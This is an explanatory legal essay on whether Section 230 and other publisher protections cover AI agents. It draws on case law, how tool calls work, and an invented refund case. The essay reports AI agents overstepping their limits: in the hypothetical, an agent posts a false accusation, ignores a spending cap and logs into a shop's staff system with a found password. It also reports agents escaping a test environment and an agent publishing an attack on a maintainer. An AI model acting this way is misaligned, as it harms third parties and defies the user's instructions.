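# Whether legal protections for publishers cover AI systems that act

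## What the shields protect, and what an AI agent does

American law gives unusual protection to people and companies that publish words or carry the words of others. A social network that hosts a false accusation, or a publisher whose guidebook contains a dangerous mistake, often owes the injured person nothing. The protection comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (a 1996 federal statute), the First Amendment, and rules of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that spare publishers. Each of these shields protects a defendant from liability because the claim concerns words.

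Lawmakers and judges shaped these shields for defendants that printed, hosted or passed on something for a person to read. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks through other software, such as buying, sending, posting or logging in. The model produces text, as a chatbot does, but other software can act on that text to spend money or open an account before anyone has read it. Courts, scholars and legislators disagree about whether the shields cover those actions.

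### Section 230

The statute's main use is hard to guess from its official heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under its operative sentence, subsection (c)(1), courts may not treat any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of "any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. So the person who made a statement has to answer for it, and the service that carried it does not. *Section 230* (2023), an explainer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says the principle is that people answer for what they themselves do and say on the internet, and mostly not for what others do or say there. Under that principle, people's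 own actions are unprotected, just as their own statements are.

Congress wrote the sentence in response to a case about a message board. Under the common law of defamation (false statements that damage a reputation), a newspaper was strictly liable for a libel it printed, meaning liable even if it had not been careless. A newsstand or a library was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the libel in what it handed out. In 1991 a federal trial court in New York treated the online service CompuServe like a newsstand, because CompuServe had no editorial control over the newsletter in dispute. Four years later a New York state court treated a rival service, Prodigy, like a newspaper, after an unidentified user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on one of Prodigy's boards. Brannon and Holmes (2024), two attorneys at the Congressional Research Service, explain in *Section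 230*, an overview for Congress, that the court found editorial control because Prodigy ran screening software and appointed "Board Leaders" to delete offensive messages. Prodigy objected that it could not read every message before it appeared, but it lost. After the ruling, a service that wanted to avoid lawsuits would do best not to moderate at all.

Representative Christopher Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward" on the floor of the House, and with Ron Wyden he offered the amendment that became Section 230. The conference report, which records what the two chambers agreed, lists overruling Prodigy among the section's specific purposes. Cox said the amendment was also meant to keep the federal government from regulating what people put on the internet.

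The first federal appeals court to interpret the new statute read it broadly. In April 1995 someone posted advertisements on an America Online board for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ads. Within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Zeran argued that once he had told AOL of the hoax, it had a duty to take the messages down promptly and screen for more. In *Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson held that the statute bars suits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. He also rejected a duty triggered by complaints. He reasoned that a service with millions of users would have to investigate every complaint quickly, and since it could be liable only for leaving a message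 up, it would delete whatever anyone complained about.

Wilkinson added that the person who posted the messages would not escape accountability, but in practice that person did. Zeran never sued the poster, and said that AOL's poor records had made it impossible to identify them. Section 230 therefore presupposes a culpable speaker, but it applies even when the victim cannot reach that speaker.

### The three-part test

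Courts now break subsection (c)(1) into three questions. Judge O'Scannlain, in *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc* (2009), set them out for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the West:

1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service?
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information?
3. Did another information content provider supply that information?

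A single "no" means that subsection (c)(1) does not bar the claim.

Defendants rarely fail on the first question, whether they count as an interactive computer service. Brannon and Holmes list Google, Amazon, Craigslist, broadband companies, libraries and even employers among those that courts have accepted. The definition also covers an "access software provider", which includes anyone who supplies tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Congress chose those words in 1996, and they describe a fair part of what a company offers when it puts a language model online.

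The second question decided most of *Barnes* itself. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had put up false profiles of her on Yahoo, with nude photographs and her work telephone number, and strange men began to call and visit her office. She wrote to Yahoo repeatedly. Its director of communications eventually called and told her the company would take care of it, but nothing happened for about two months. Barnes sued on the theory that Yahoo had undertaken a service and performed it carelessly. O'Scannlain wrote that a court must ask whether the duty at issue "derives from the defendant's status or conduct as a 'publisher or speaker'", whatever the claim is called. Removing content is something publishers do, so Section 230 barred the claim for carelessness. But Barnes had also relied on the telephone call as a promise, and the court let that claim go forward over the same failure to remove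 the profiles, because a duty to keep a promise comes from having made it.

If the source of the duty decides a case about an AI agent, the defendant must show more than that words were involved somewhere in the events. A plaintiff also can't avoid the shield just by relabeling a complaint about published content as one about negligence.

The third question was easy in 1997 and in 2009, since nobody suggested that AOL or Yahoo had written the offending messages. It is much harder when a model has composed the sentence. A company can host some material and create other material, and under the phrase "in whole or in part" it can lose protection for material it only partly created. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that if the protection extends to what a generative product writes, a person defamed by the product may be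 unable to sue its supplier.

Section 230 also has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and certain sex-trafficking claims. It therefore does not block a federal prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law against unauthorized access to computers.

Courts and commentators commonly call the protection an immunity, but in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit interpreted it narrowly. Meta had asked a trial court to dismiss claims, within a litigation of several thousand suits, that Facebook and Instagram are built to be addictive to the young. The court refused in part, and Meta appealed at once. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal, holding that Section 230 is a defense to liability and gives no right to avoid a trial. A company that fails to get a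 claim dismissed early must now usually wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will have to pay for long lawsuits that the statute ultimately forbids, and will take down users' speech to avoid them. The expense is real, though companies can still file an early motion to dismiss, and a trial judge can still permit an early appeal. Makers of AI agents, many of them based in California, may therefore find even a good Section 230 defense expensive.

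### The other two shields

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Because a court's award of damages counts as government action, the amendment limits private lawsuits even where no statute does. The Supreme Court has used it to require proof of fault in most defamation suits against the press, which removed much of the old strict liability for newspapers. Unlike Section 230, it protects a defendant's own words as well as the words of others. In most other respects it is the weaker shield, since the protection varies with the kind of speech and a plaintiff who can prove enough fault may still win. Brannon and Holmes expect that it would stop some claims over decisions to host or remove content, but probably fewer than Section 230 stops now. For AI agents, a court would first have to decide whether text written for a machine to execute is speech at all.

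The tort rules for publishers concern people who are harmed because they trusted what they read. The seller of a defective kettle must pay for the burns it causes, however careful the factory was. American courts have generally refused to extend that strict liability to the contents of books, so a reader poisoned after following a mushroom guide usually cannot hold the publisher strictly liable or show that it had a duty to check the author's facts. The rule does not protect publishers from defamation claims. It also developed from cases in which readers believed what they read and acted on it, so a human decision always came between the page and the injury.

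### How a tool call turns text into an act

A language model takes in text and puts out text. The software around the model, which engineers often call a harness, makes it an AI agent. The product's provider writes a list of tools, giving each tool a name, a short description in ordinary language, and the fields that a request to use it must fill in. A shopping tool might have fields for the product number, quantity and payment method. The harness gives the model this list together with the user's request.

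The model then generates text as usual. Because its developer has trained it on many examples of tool use, some of that text is a tool call, a short block in a fixed format that names a tool and gives a value for each field. A tool call to place an order might give the product number, a quantity of one, and the card on file. In a chat window with no tools attached, this block would only be displayed as text. The harness scans the output for tool calls, and when it finds one, it sends the matching request to the shop's server, which handles it much as it would a customer's click on "Buy". The server's reply, such as an order number or an error message, goes back to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times in a long task. Some AI agents work through an ordinary screen instead. The harness gives the model a picture of the page, the model outputs the position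 of a button or a string of keystrokes, and the harness moves the pointer and types.

Several features of this arrangement are legally relevant. The harness is ordinary software that a company wrote and can program to ask the user before making a payment, refuse orders over a set sum, or block certain sites. The agent's access usually comes from a user who has connected an email account or a bank card. In the tool call, the aim came from the user and the price from a web page, while the model chose the wording and the timing, so it is not easy to say who "provided" the information.

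Tool calls also differ in who receives them. An email or a public post reaches a human reader and can mislead or defame like any other writing. An order goes to a machine but can bind someone to a contract. A password entered by a tool call isn't meant for any person to read, and its only function is to open the account.

### The parties, and the refund case

Disputes about AI agents often involve five parties. The developer trains the model. The provider offers the agent product to the public, and is often the same company as the developer. A deployer is a business that uses an AI agent to deal with its own customers, applicants or suppliers. The user gives the AI agent its task. A third party is anyone else whom the AI agent's act affects. The AI agent is not a party, since American law does not recognize it as a person and nobody can collect damages from it. In law, "agent" has long meant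 a person, here called a legal agent, who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Whether the rules for legal agents fit software is a separate dispute.

Take an invented case. A woman has bought a coffee machine that does not work, and the shop has not answered her emails. She opens an AI agent on her laptop, to which she has already connected her email and a credit card, and types: "get my money back from this shop and find a replacement for under $500". Then she goes out. By the time she returns, the AI agent has done three things:

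- It has posted on a public review site, under her name, that the shop is a fraud which takes payment for goods it knows to be broken. This is false.
- It has ordered a replacement from another seller for $2,600.
- It has entered the first shop's internal staff system, with a password it found online, in order to look up the status of her refund.

She is the user, and the company behind the product is the provider. The shop, the second seller and the review site are third parties. There is no deployer, though the shop would be one if it had put its own AI agent in charge of refunds.

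The law is fairly settled for the review site. It is an online service, the shop could sue it only as the publisher of the accusation, and the accusation came from outside the site, so it passes all three parts of the *Barnes* test. The shop's position against the user and the provider is much less clear, because either or both may count as having created the accusation. The $2,600 order harmed nobody's reputation, and the woman and the second seller will argue about whether she has to pay for it. The shop's complaint about the staff system is that someone entered it without permission, and the shop would have that complaint even if the AI agent had written nothing a human could read.

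The third event is the least far-fetched. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had breached three companies during security tests. In an August 2026 post under Techdirt's *negligence* tag, Mike Masnick discussed these incidents alongside a new Ninth Circuit ruling on the CFAA, under which a person, not the software, does the "accessing". He wrote that the hard part "is figuring out which person".

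## The view that the shields carry over to agents

The view that existing law already protects AI agents grew out of an argument about chatbots. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that Section 230 covers ChatGPT and ought to. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) called her case persuasive, and Mike Masnick found it convincing in Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the statute, disagree. Miers was writing about a product that answers questions, so her argument must be extended somewhat to cover software that places orders.

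### Software that picks, chooses and forwards

The argument starts with the statute's definition of an interactive computer service, which covers an access software provider that gives "multiple users" access to a server, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. An AI agent easily meets that definition if its model runs on the provider's servers and thousands of customers connect to it, but a model that one person downloads and runs alone on a laptop may not.

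Subsection (f)(4) lists tools that filter, screen, pick, choose, analyze or digest content, and tools that "transmit, receive, display, forward, cache, search, subset, organize, reorganize, or translate" it. Much of what an AI agent does fits that list. In the refund case, the agent might digest the first shop's returns policy, search for replacement machines, analyze their prices and transmit an order.

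A defender can argue from this list that Congress expected covered services to do these things and keep their protection. If digesting or translating a document were enough to make a company an information content provider, the definition of covered services would include companies whose ordinary work disqualified them from protection.

That reasoning works well for summarizing and forwarding, but every verb on the list takes existing content as its object, and none of them means "compose". David Inserra (2026), in a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes Justice Gorsuch making this distinction. Gorsuch said that AI that writes poetry or polemics produces something that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that Section 230 does not protect it. Qualifying as an access software provider also settles only the first *Barnes* question. The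 company still has to show that someone else supplied the information.

### The neutral-tools argument

On that point Miers relied on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com, a site for people seeking housemates, made users choose answers from drop-down menus, some of which allegedly aided illegal discrimination. The Ninth Circuit, sitting en banc (with more than the usual three judges), held that the site could be liable for the menus but was protected for whatever users typed in an open box marked "additional comments". The court asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. A blank box does not, because it works the same way for lawful and unlawful text. Courts call such a feature a neutral tool.

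Later courts applied similar reasoning to software that produces text automatically. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, the Sixth Circuit protected the snippets that Google displays under its search results, because the words came from the pages the search had found. In *Obado v. Magedson*, a court protected autocomplete suggestions because they showed only that other people had connected the plaintiff's name with certain terms. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds two appeals court decisions that protected recommendation algorithms, *Force v. Facebook* and *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*. It also describes *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal trial court in California held that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts.

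Miers compared ChatGPT's prompt window to the comments box. She argued that the user decides what to ask, the answer draws on text that other people wrote, and OpenAI does not encourage unlawful requests and has built the product to refuse many of them. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* similarly argues that the developer may supply only the machinery, while others supply the training data and the prompt. Replying to a reader under her Techdirt article, Miers conceded that the point about remixed training data was not her strongest, since courts were growing reluctant to accept it. She relied more on the argument that the user is the original content provider because the user's prompt starts the process.

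This second version suits some of an AI agent's work very well. If a user dictates a libelous email and tells an agent to send it, the user has supplied the words and the agent has done what an email program does. Even when the instruction is looser, the user sets the goal and often supplies the names, addresses and spending limit. A provider should not lose protection merely because a language model filled in the recipient's address.

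The argument weakens as the model contributes more of the content. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a court treated how much Meta's AI tools contributed to advertisements as a question of fact. Even the protection for recommendation algorithms is less secure than it was. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendation of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child was TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. The Ninth Circuit kept its existing rule on algorithms in *Doe v. Meta* (2026), but concurring judges pressed to narrow it (Forster, 2026, *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*). The plaintiffs have petitioned the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposes the petition (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

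Miers has changed her mind about Section 230. Elizabeth Nolan Brown's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, in Reason, quotes Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, as saying that chatbots express "the developers' own editorial framing". On this view, providers at least partly create the output, so Section 230 does not protect them. She expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity. Inserra still calls the comparison with search engines "logically consistent", but he thinks it unlikely to persuade the courts quickly. Under Miers's new position, providers could still invoke the First Amendment, which protects a company's own speech, but only where the AI agent's output is speech.

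### What a rule against AI would also catch

Much of the remaining case for the view is about policy. According to Hiroki's account of a panel discussion, Miers argued that a blanket rule denying Section 230 to AI systems could also reach the ranking, sorting and editing of other people's content. The difficulty is defining AI. Inserra points out that people once called spam filters and Microsoft's Clippy "artificial intelligence", and websites now use language models to find abusive posts or sort reviews. If a statute removed protection from any service using AI, the review site in the refund case might be held liable for the accusation against the shop because it had used software to decide where the accusation appeared.

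Nolan Brown makes a related argument against a blanket exclusion. She expects that some companies, especially small ones, would find the legal risk too great and that consumers would lose useful tools as a result. She would let courts decide case by case, based on the type of application, the user's part in the output and the developer's guardrails.

These are good reasons to draft an exclusion narrowly, but they do not justify shielding the provider of a shopping agent from liability for a purchase. A legislature could exclude purchases and newly written statements from protection without excluding ranking. Nolan Brown concedes that Section 230 perhaps should not protect generative AI providers in most cases.

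### Early dismissal and *California v. Meta*

Many defenders of Section 230 value it most because it ends weak suits early. Inserra, citing a 2019 report by the startup group Engine, says a motion to dismiss usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, and at most about $80,000. If the motion fails, the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions, and the bill can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A small company may settle a case it would have won to avoid that expense.

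Miers thought generative products were especially exposed to lawsuits, because a malicious user can type the request most likely to produce an unlawful answer and then sue over it. She also worried that, without protection, companies would have less reason to build guardrails. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar who thinks Section 230 does not cover ChatGPT, shares some of her concern about cost. She quotes his warning that companies might have to alter their products state by state or withdraw them from some states.

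Evidence on how much the shield helps young companies is thin. Inserra cites a 2019 study by Masnick in which 28 percent of social media startups succeeded, compared with just under 8 percent of digital music startups, which faced stricter copyright rules. But music startups also had to license songs from record companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the liability rule.

*California v. Meta*, the August 2026 ruling over addictive design, weakened the promise of an early exit. The rule that appeals wait for a final judgment has an exception, called the collateral order doctrine. A party may appeal at once if the order meets all of these conditions:

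- It conclusively settles the disputed question.
- It resolves an important issue separate from the merits of the case.
- An appeal after final judgment could not effectively review it.

A right not to stand trial can meet the last condition because it is lost once the trial happens, but a right not to pay damages usually doesn't, since a later appeal can overturn the judgment. Meta therefore had to show that Section 230 gives immunity from suit as well as a defense to liability.

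Meta relied mainly on subsection (e)(3), under which "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that because the second half already bars liability, the first half must bar the lawsuit itself. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the Ninth Circuit panel, read the whole sentence as a rule about which state laws survive. The first half might cover suits for injunctions and the second orders by state agencies, or Congress might have repeated itself to be safe. The original House bill lacked the sentence, and the conference report called the later changes "minor modifications", which would be an odd description of a new right to avoid trial.

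Nguyen also compared Section 230 with statutes in which Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit. One antitrust provision spares defendants "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial", but Section 230 has no such words. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. Nguyen acknowledged that her own court had sometimes called Section 230 an immunity from suit, but it had not previously decided whether a defendant could appeal on that basis. Meta also failed the other conditions, because the trial judge had let the claims proceed only "for now" and the defense could not be separated from the facts of each claim.

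Cope objects that the panel passed over a sentence in *Roommates.com*, where the en banc court said that Section 230 must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles" as well as from ultimate liability. She compares the statute to qualified immunity, which lets government officials appeal at once so that fear of litigation does not distort their work. Masnick's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (Techdirt, 2026) quotes another line from *Roommates.com*, about websites facing "death by ten thousand duck-bites", and notes that more than 3,000 suits can now go forward.

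The critics have support from another court. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026), decided four months earlier, Justice Wendlandt read the same words in subsection (e)(3) to mean that nobody may start the suit. The court let Meta appeal immediately, but Meta lost because the state's claims concerned Meta's own design choices and statements about safety. On the question of federal appeals, Nguyen's reading is stronger, since the Supreme Court normally requires an explicit guarantee against trial. Cope and Masnick are more persuasive about the purpose of the shield, because it protects a small defendant much less if they must first pay for a trial.

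EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit panel did not decide whether Section 230 covers the features at issue. EPIC, a privacy group, had filed a brief against Meta. The panel also denied a request to halt a trial, which was due to start that week according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026). The panel's ruling binds federal trial courts in the circuit unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. In a separate case from Nevada, Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to decide how far subsection (c)(1) reaches. The answer could matter more for AI agents than the rule on appeals.

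Providers of AI agents have more to lose from the ruling than ordinary message boards do. When a user clearly wrote the post, a trial judge can usually dismiss the claim against the board, leaving the plaintiff to appeal. If a model wrote the text, however, the judge may want evidence about who contributed what. The judge then denies the provider's motion to dismiss, and the provider must normally pay for discovery, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court considers its defense.

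Some AI companies may prefer not to argue that the shields cover agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that a defendant who can win on another ground, such as that nobody could reasonably take the output as a statement of fact, has little reason to risk losing a broader protection. That caution gives courts fewer chances to test the view.

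### The refund case on this view

A defender would treat the woman as the information content provider of the false review, because she set the AI agent to work and the review appeared under her name. On this view, the shop can sue her, and the company only supplied a neutral tool. If the AI agent had copied the accusation from another customer's complaint, the snippet cases would help the company further. But the woman asked for a refund, not a review, and she never called the shop a fraud. A person typed the comments in *Roommates.com*, and the words in *O'Kroley* were already on a web page, whereas here the model may have composed the accusation itself, with no human author.

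The woman could raise Section 230 too, since it protects users as well as providers. She would say that the company's model supplied the accusation, and the company would say that her prompt did. If both defenses succeeded, the shop would have nobody to sue. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Nolan Brown quotes in Reason, warned that immunity for libelous AI output would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

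For the $2,600 order, the defender would say that the software merely transmitted a request built from the woman's goal and the seller's listing. But she had set a limit of $500, and if she sues the provider, she will complain that its product ignored her instruction. A duty to follow a customer's instruction does not obviously come from being a publisher. The defender's best reply is that the provider could meet this duty only by checking third-party content before sending it, and the Ninth Circuit accepts that Section 230 bars claims that would force a company to monitor such content. However, the seller only stated a price, which the model then chose to pay.

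The view is weakest for the staff login. A stranger put the password online, and the statute lists "transmit", but the shop is complaining about the entry into its system and would have the same complaint if the password had been a string of random characters. The exception for federal criminal law would not cover a civil suit by the shop, so the provider could still plead Section 230, but the defense would probably fail. If the shop sued under the CFAA, it would still have to show whose access it was, given the ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that Techdirt reported.

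The neutral-tools argument depends on somebody having asked for what the AI did, and nobody asked for the review, the overpriced order or the break-in. Miers saw this difficulty in 2023, when she told a reader that once an AI acts entirely on its own, without any human prompting, "who knows". The reader then asked who the creator would be if the AI's output became its next prompt. AI agents now work in much the same way. After the woman's one sentence, the harness kept feeding the model its own earlier output and the replies of other computers while she was out.

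## The view that Section 230 never covered what a model writes

Miers's doubt about an AI that prompts itself matters only if a user's prompt makes the user the author of the answer. Many lawyers reject that premise. They hold that the company behind a language model is at least partly responsible for every new sentence the model writes, whether in a chat window or in an email that an AI agent sends while its user is out. If they are right, the move from chatbots to AI agents changes little under Section 230, because the law never protected the company for what its model wrote.

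### Who creates a generated sentence

The argument starts from the words "in whole or in part" in the definition of an information content provider. Because partial responsibility is enough to make a company a content provider, it cannot keep its protection by showing that the user typed the prompt or that strangers wrote the training data. Several people can be content providers for the same sentence, in which case Section 230 protects none of them from liability for it.

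Read literally, "in part" would cover almost any help with a post, including a spell checker. The Ninth Circuit avoided that result with the material-contribution test from *Roommates.com*. In the court's example, a website that corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps its protection. It would lose protection by deleting the word "not" from a message saying that a named person did not steal an artwork, because the deletion would make the message libelous.

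Much then depends on whether the falsehood came from the model or the user. If someone asks a chatbot an innocent question about a neighbor and the model invents a criminal conviction, the company's software has supplied what makes the answer unlawful. But the user has supplied the unlawful part if they type a lie and ask for a more fluent version, and the model's work is then closer to correcting the spelling.

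Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, makes a similar distinction in an interview for Nolan (2025), *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*. She says that immunity often still applies when AI extracts quotations, snippets or sources, as a search engine does. But chatbots generate new text for each prompt, which she thinks looks more like "authored speech".

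Wyden and, according to Reason, Cox also think that the statute they wrote does not cover chatbots. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after passing it. Neither man is hostile to Section 230, and in 2023 they filed a Supreme Court brief arguing that it protected YouTube's recommendations.

The usual reply is that a model only remixes text that other people wrote. A lawyer for Robby Starbuck, an activist who is suing Google over its chatbot's output, disputes this in the Daily Journal article *Defamation by chatbot*. The article argues that the reply should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the false information existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it. It also cites Volokh's observation that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before, yet the law still treats people as authors.

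Two suits from 2026 show that a court may have to decide who is responsible for each part of a sentence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and selling unregistered securities. A court ruled against him on registration only, and he settled the rest without admitting anything. He says that Google's and X's AI products stated that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud. Volokh notes in *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the output seems right to attribute the accusation to the SEC but wrong to attribute it to a court. By his count, these were the eighth and ninth such libel suits in the United States. If the model added the court ruling, the material-contribution test makes the company answerable for that phrase, though every other word came from a government press release.

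### Meta's advertising tools

American judges have applied this reasoning mainly to advertisements. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook advertisements in which scammers used his likeness to promote fraudulent investments. He alleged that Meta's tools changed how the advertisements looked to attract more clicks. A federal trial court in northern California accepted that this, if true, was enough of a contribution for Meta to lose Section 230's protection, and let the case continue.

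In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court decided *Bouck v. Meta*, which involved stronger allegations. The plaintiffs had lost money in a pump-and-dump, a scheme whose organizers talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares at the inflated price. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had drawn the plaintiffs in. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, describes one in which the television investor Kevin O'Leary appeared to promote a private group for stock tips. The plaintiffs said that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images to go with an advertiser's message.

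Seeborg gave the example of an advertiser who asks for an ad promising astronomical weekly returns. The tool might add a line such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a reference to "our proven system". The scammers may have inspired that language, he wrote, but "it was all Meta". He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he assumed the plaintiffs' account was true and made no finding about what the tool had written.

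On the same day, Seeborg decided a companion case the other way. In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the plaintiffs were financial professionals, and similar advertisements had falsely shown them endorsing the stocks. They alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, but not that its tools had written them. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred their claims because the scammers alone had chosen the false content. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), offers one reading of *Bouck*, under which Section 230 does not cover newly created output, as opposed to text that the model copies word for word from its index or its user.

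Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers writing about *Bouck* for the firm Katten, object that the tool was neutral. It works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers, and its output depends on what they ask for. Courts had already protected tools that suggest keywords and let the advertiser choose among them. The lawyers also think Seeborg went further than he needed to, because he could have found that Meta materially contributed to the advertisements without calling them Meta's own creation. The difference matters because a plaintiff suing Meta for helping a fraud must prove that Meta knew of it, while some claims against the creator of an advertisement, such as false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, require no proof of intent.

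The neutrality objection is only partly convincing. A tool can treat all its users alike and still be the source of the words, and Advantage+ Creative allegedly added whole sentences of its own, unlike the comments box in *Roommates.com*. But the scammers supplied the central lie, the promise of enormous returns. To the extent that the tool merely restated that lie, Meta contributed less to the illegality than Seeborg's language suggests.

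No appeals court has approved the reasoning in *Bouck*, and in the end it did not help the plaintiffs. Meta argued that if it had helped write the advertisements, the suit was about Meta's own false statements in connection with the sale of securities. A 1998 statute bars most state-law class actions of that kind. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case on 11 June 2026, and in July another judge of the same court followed his ruling in two similar suits.

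### Google's overviews in Munich

A German court has gone further than any of these American rulings, though under different law. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a German publisher and the word for "scam". The AI Overview, the generated answer that appears above the links, began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also connected the publisher with companies that trap people in subscriptions. Its first cited source was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

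After two publishing companies sued, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google on 28 May 2026 not to repeat most of the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law treats a search engine that displays links as an indirect interferer, which is liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges instead treated Google as a direct interferer, which is liable for its own statements.

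PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes the court's written reasons. The overview used its own words and headings, and it contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges also reasoned that the publishers would have no adequate remedy if Google were not responsible, because they could not sue the linked sites for accusations those sites had never made. Google replied that informed users know to check AI answers. The judges held that a casual reader may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that the chance to look something up does not excuse the speaker.

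An American court could borrow the first two points almost unchanged, since they concern who created the statement. The point about remedies is harder to transfer, because the Fourth Circuit applied Section 230 even though it left Kenneth Zeran without a remedy. However, Zeran was wronged by a person he could not find, while the false connection in the Munich case had no human author.

The ruling grants only preliminary relief, and Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Security Management. Other German courts have taken similar positions. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to something a chatbot made up, and a case from Hamm is headed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. A Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that an incorrect overview could make Google liable, but dismissed the claim before it because the overview was not false.

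### What the plaintiff must still prove

A company can still win a case without Section 230, as OpenAI did in a Georgia court in May 2025 in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and its summary falsely described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, found it was false and never published it.

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling before trial on the evidence both sides have gathered. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), she found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken the output as a statement of fact, and that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce such errors showed it had been neither negligent nor malicious. These are ordinary grounds in defamation law, and Cason did not need Section 230 to rule on them.

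Starbuck has done better so far. He says Google's AI products falsely accused him of sexual assault, taking part in the Capitol riot and much else, in 22 outputs between August and October 2025. His lawyers had written to Google's legal department twice before the first of them. In July, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google*. Google had argued that Starbuck had not shown who read the statements, what harm they did, or that Google had the necessary state of mind. Its motion did not rely on Section 230.

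Adams set *Walters* aside because Cason had decided it after discovery, with evidence of exactly which warnings the reader had seen. In Delaware, a plaintiff at this stage needs only a possible case. That low standard also explains why Adams declined to rule out Starbuck's theory that Google deliberately built the chatbot to damage him, though he called it "sensational." Starbuck relies on a statement by the chatbot itself. A chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence, and the letters to Google's lawyers are likely to matter more.

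Companies have generally not tested Section 230 in these cases. Character.AI, the chatbot company sued over a teenager's suicide in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, did not invoke it. A researcher who worked on the case against the company told Nolan that the company had in a way recognized that the defense would fail. The company may also have made a tactical choice to try to win on other grounds.

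### The AI agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a real person, much as the agent in the refund case does. The agent, under the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to the code of Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, citing a rule that contributions must come from people. According to Simon Willison's blog (2026), the agent responded with a link to a post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The AI Incident Database also lists a report on the incident by the news site The Register.

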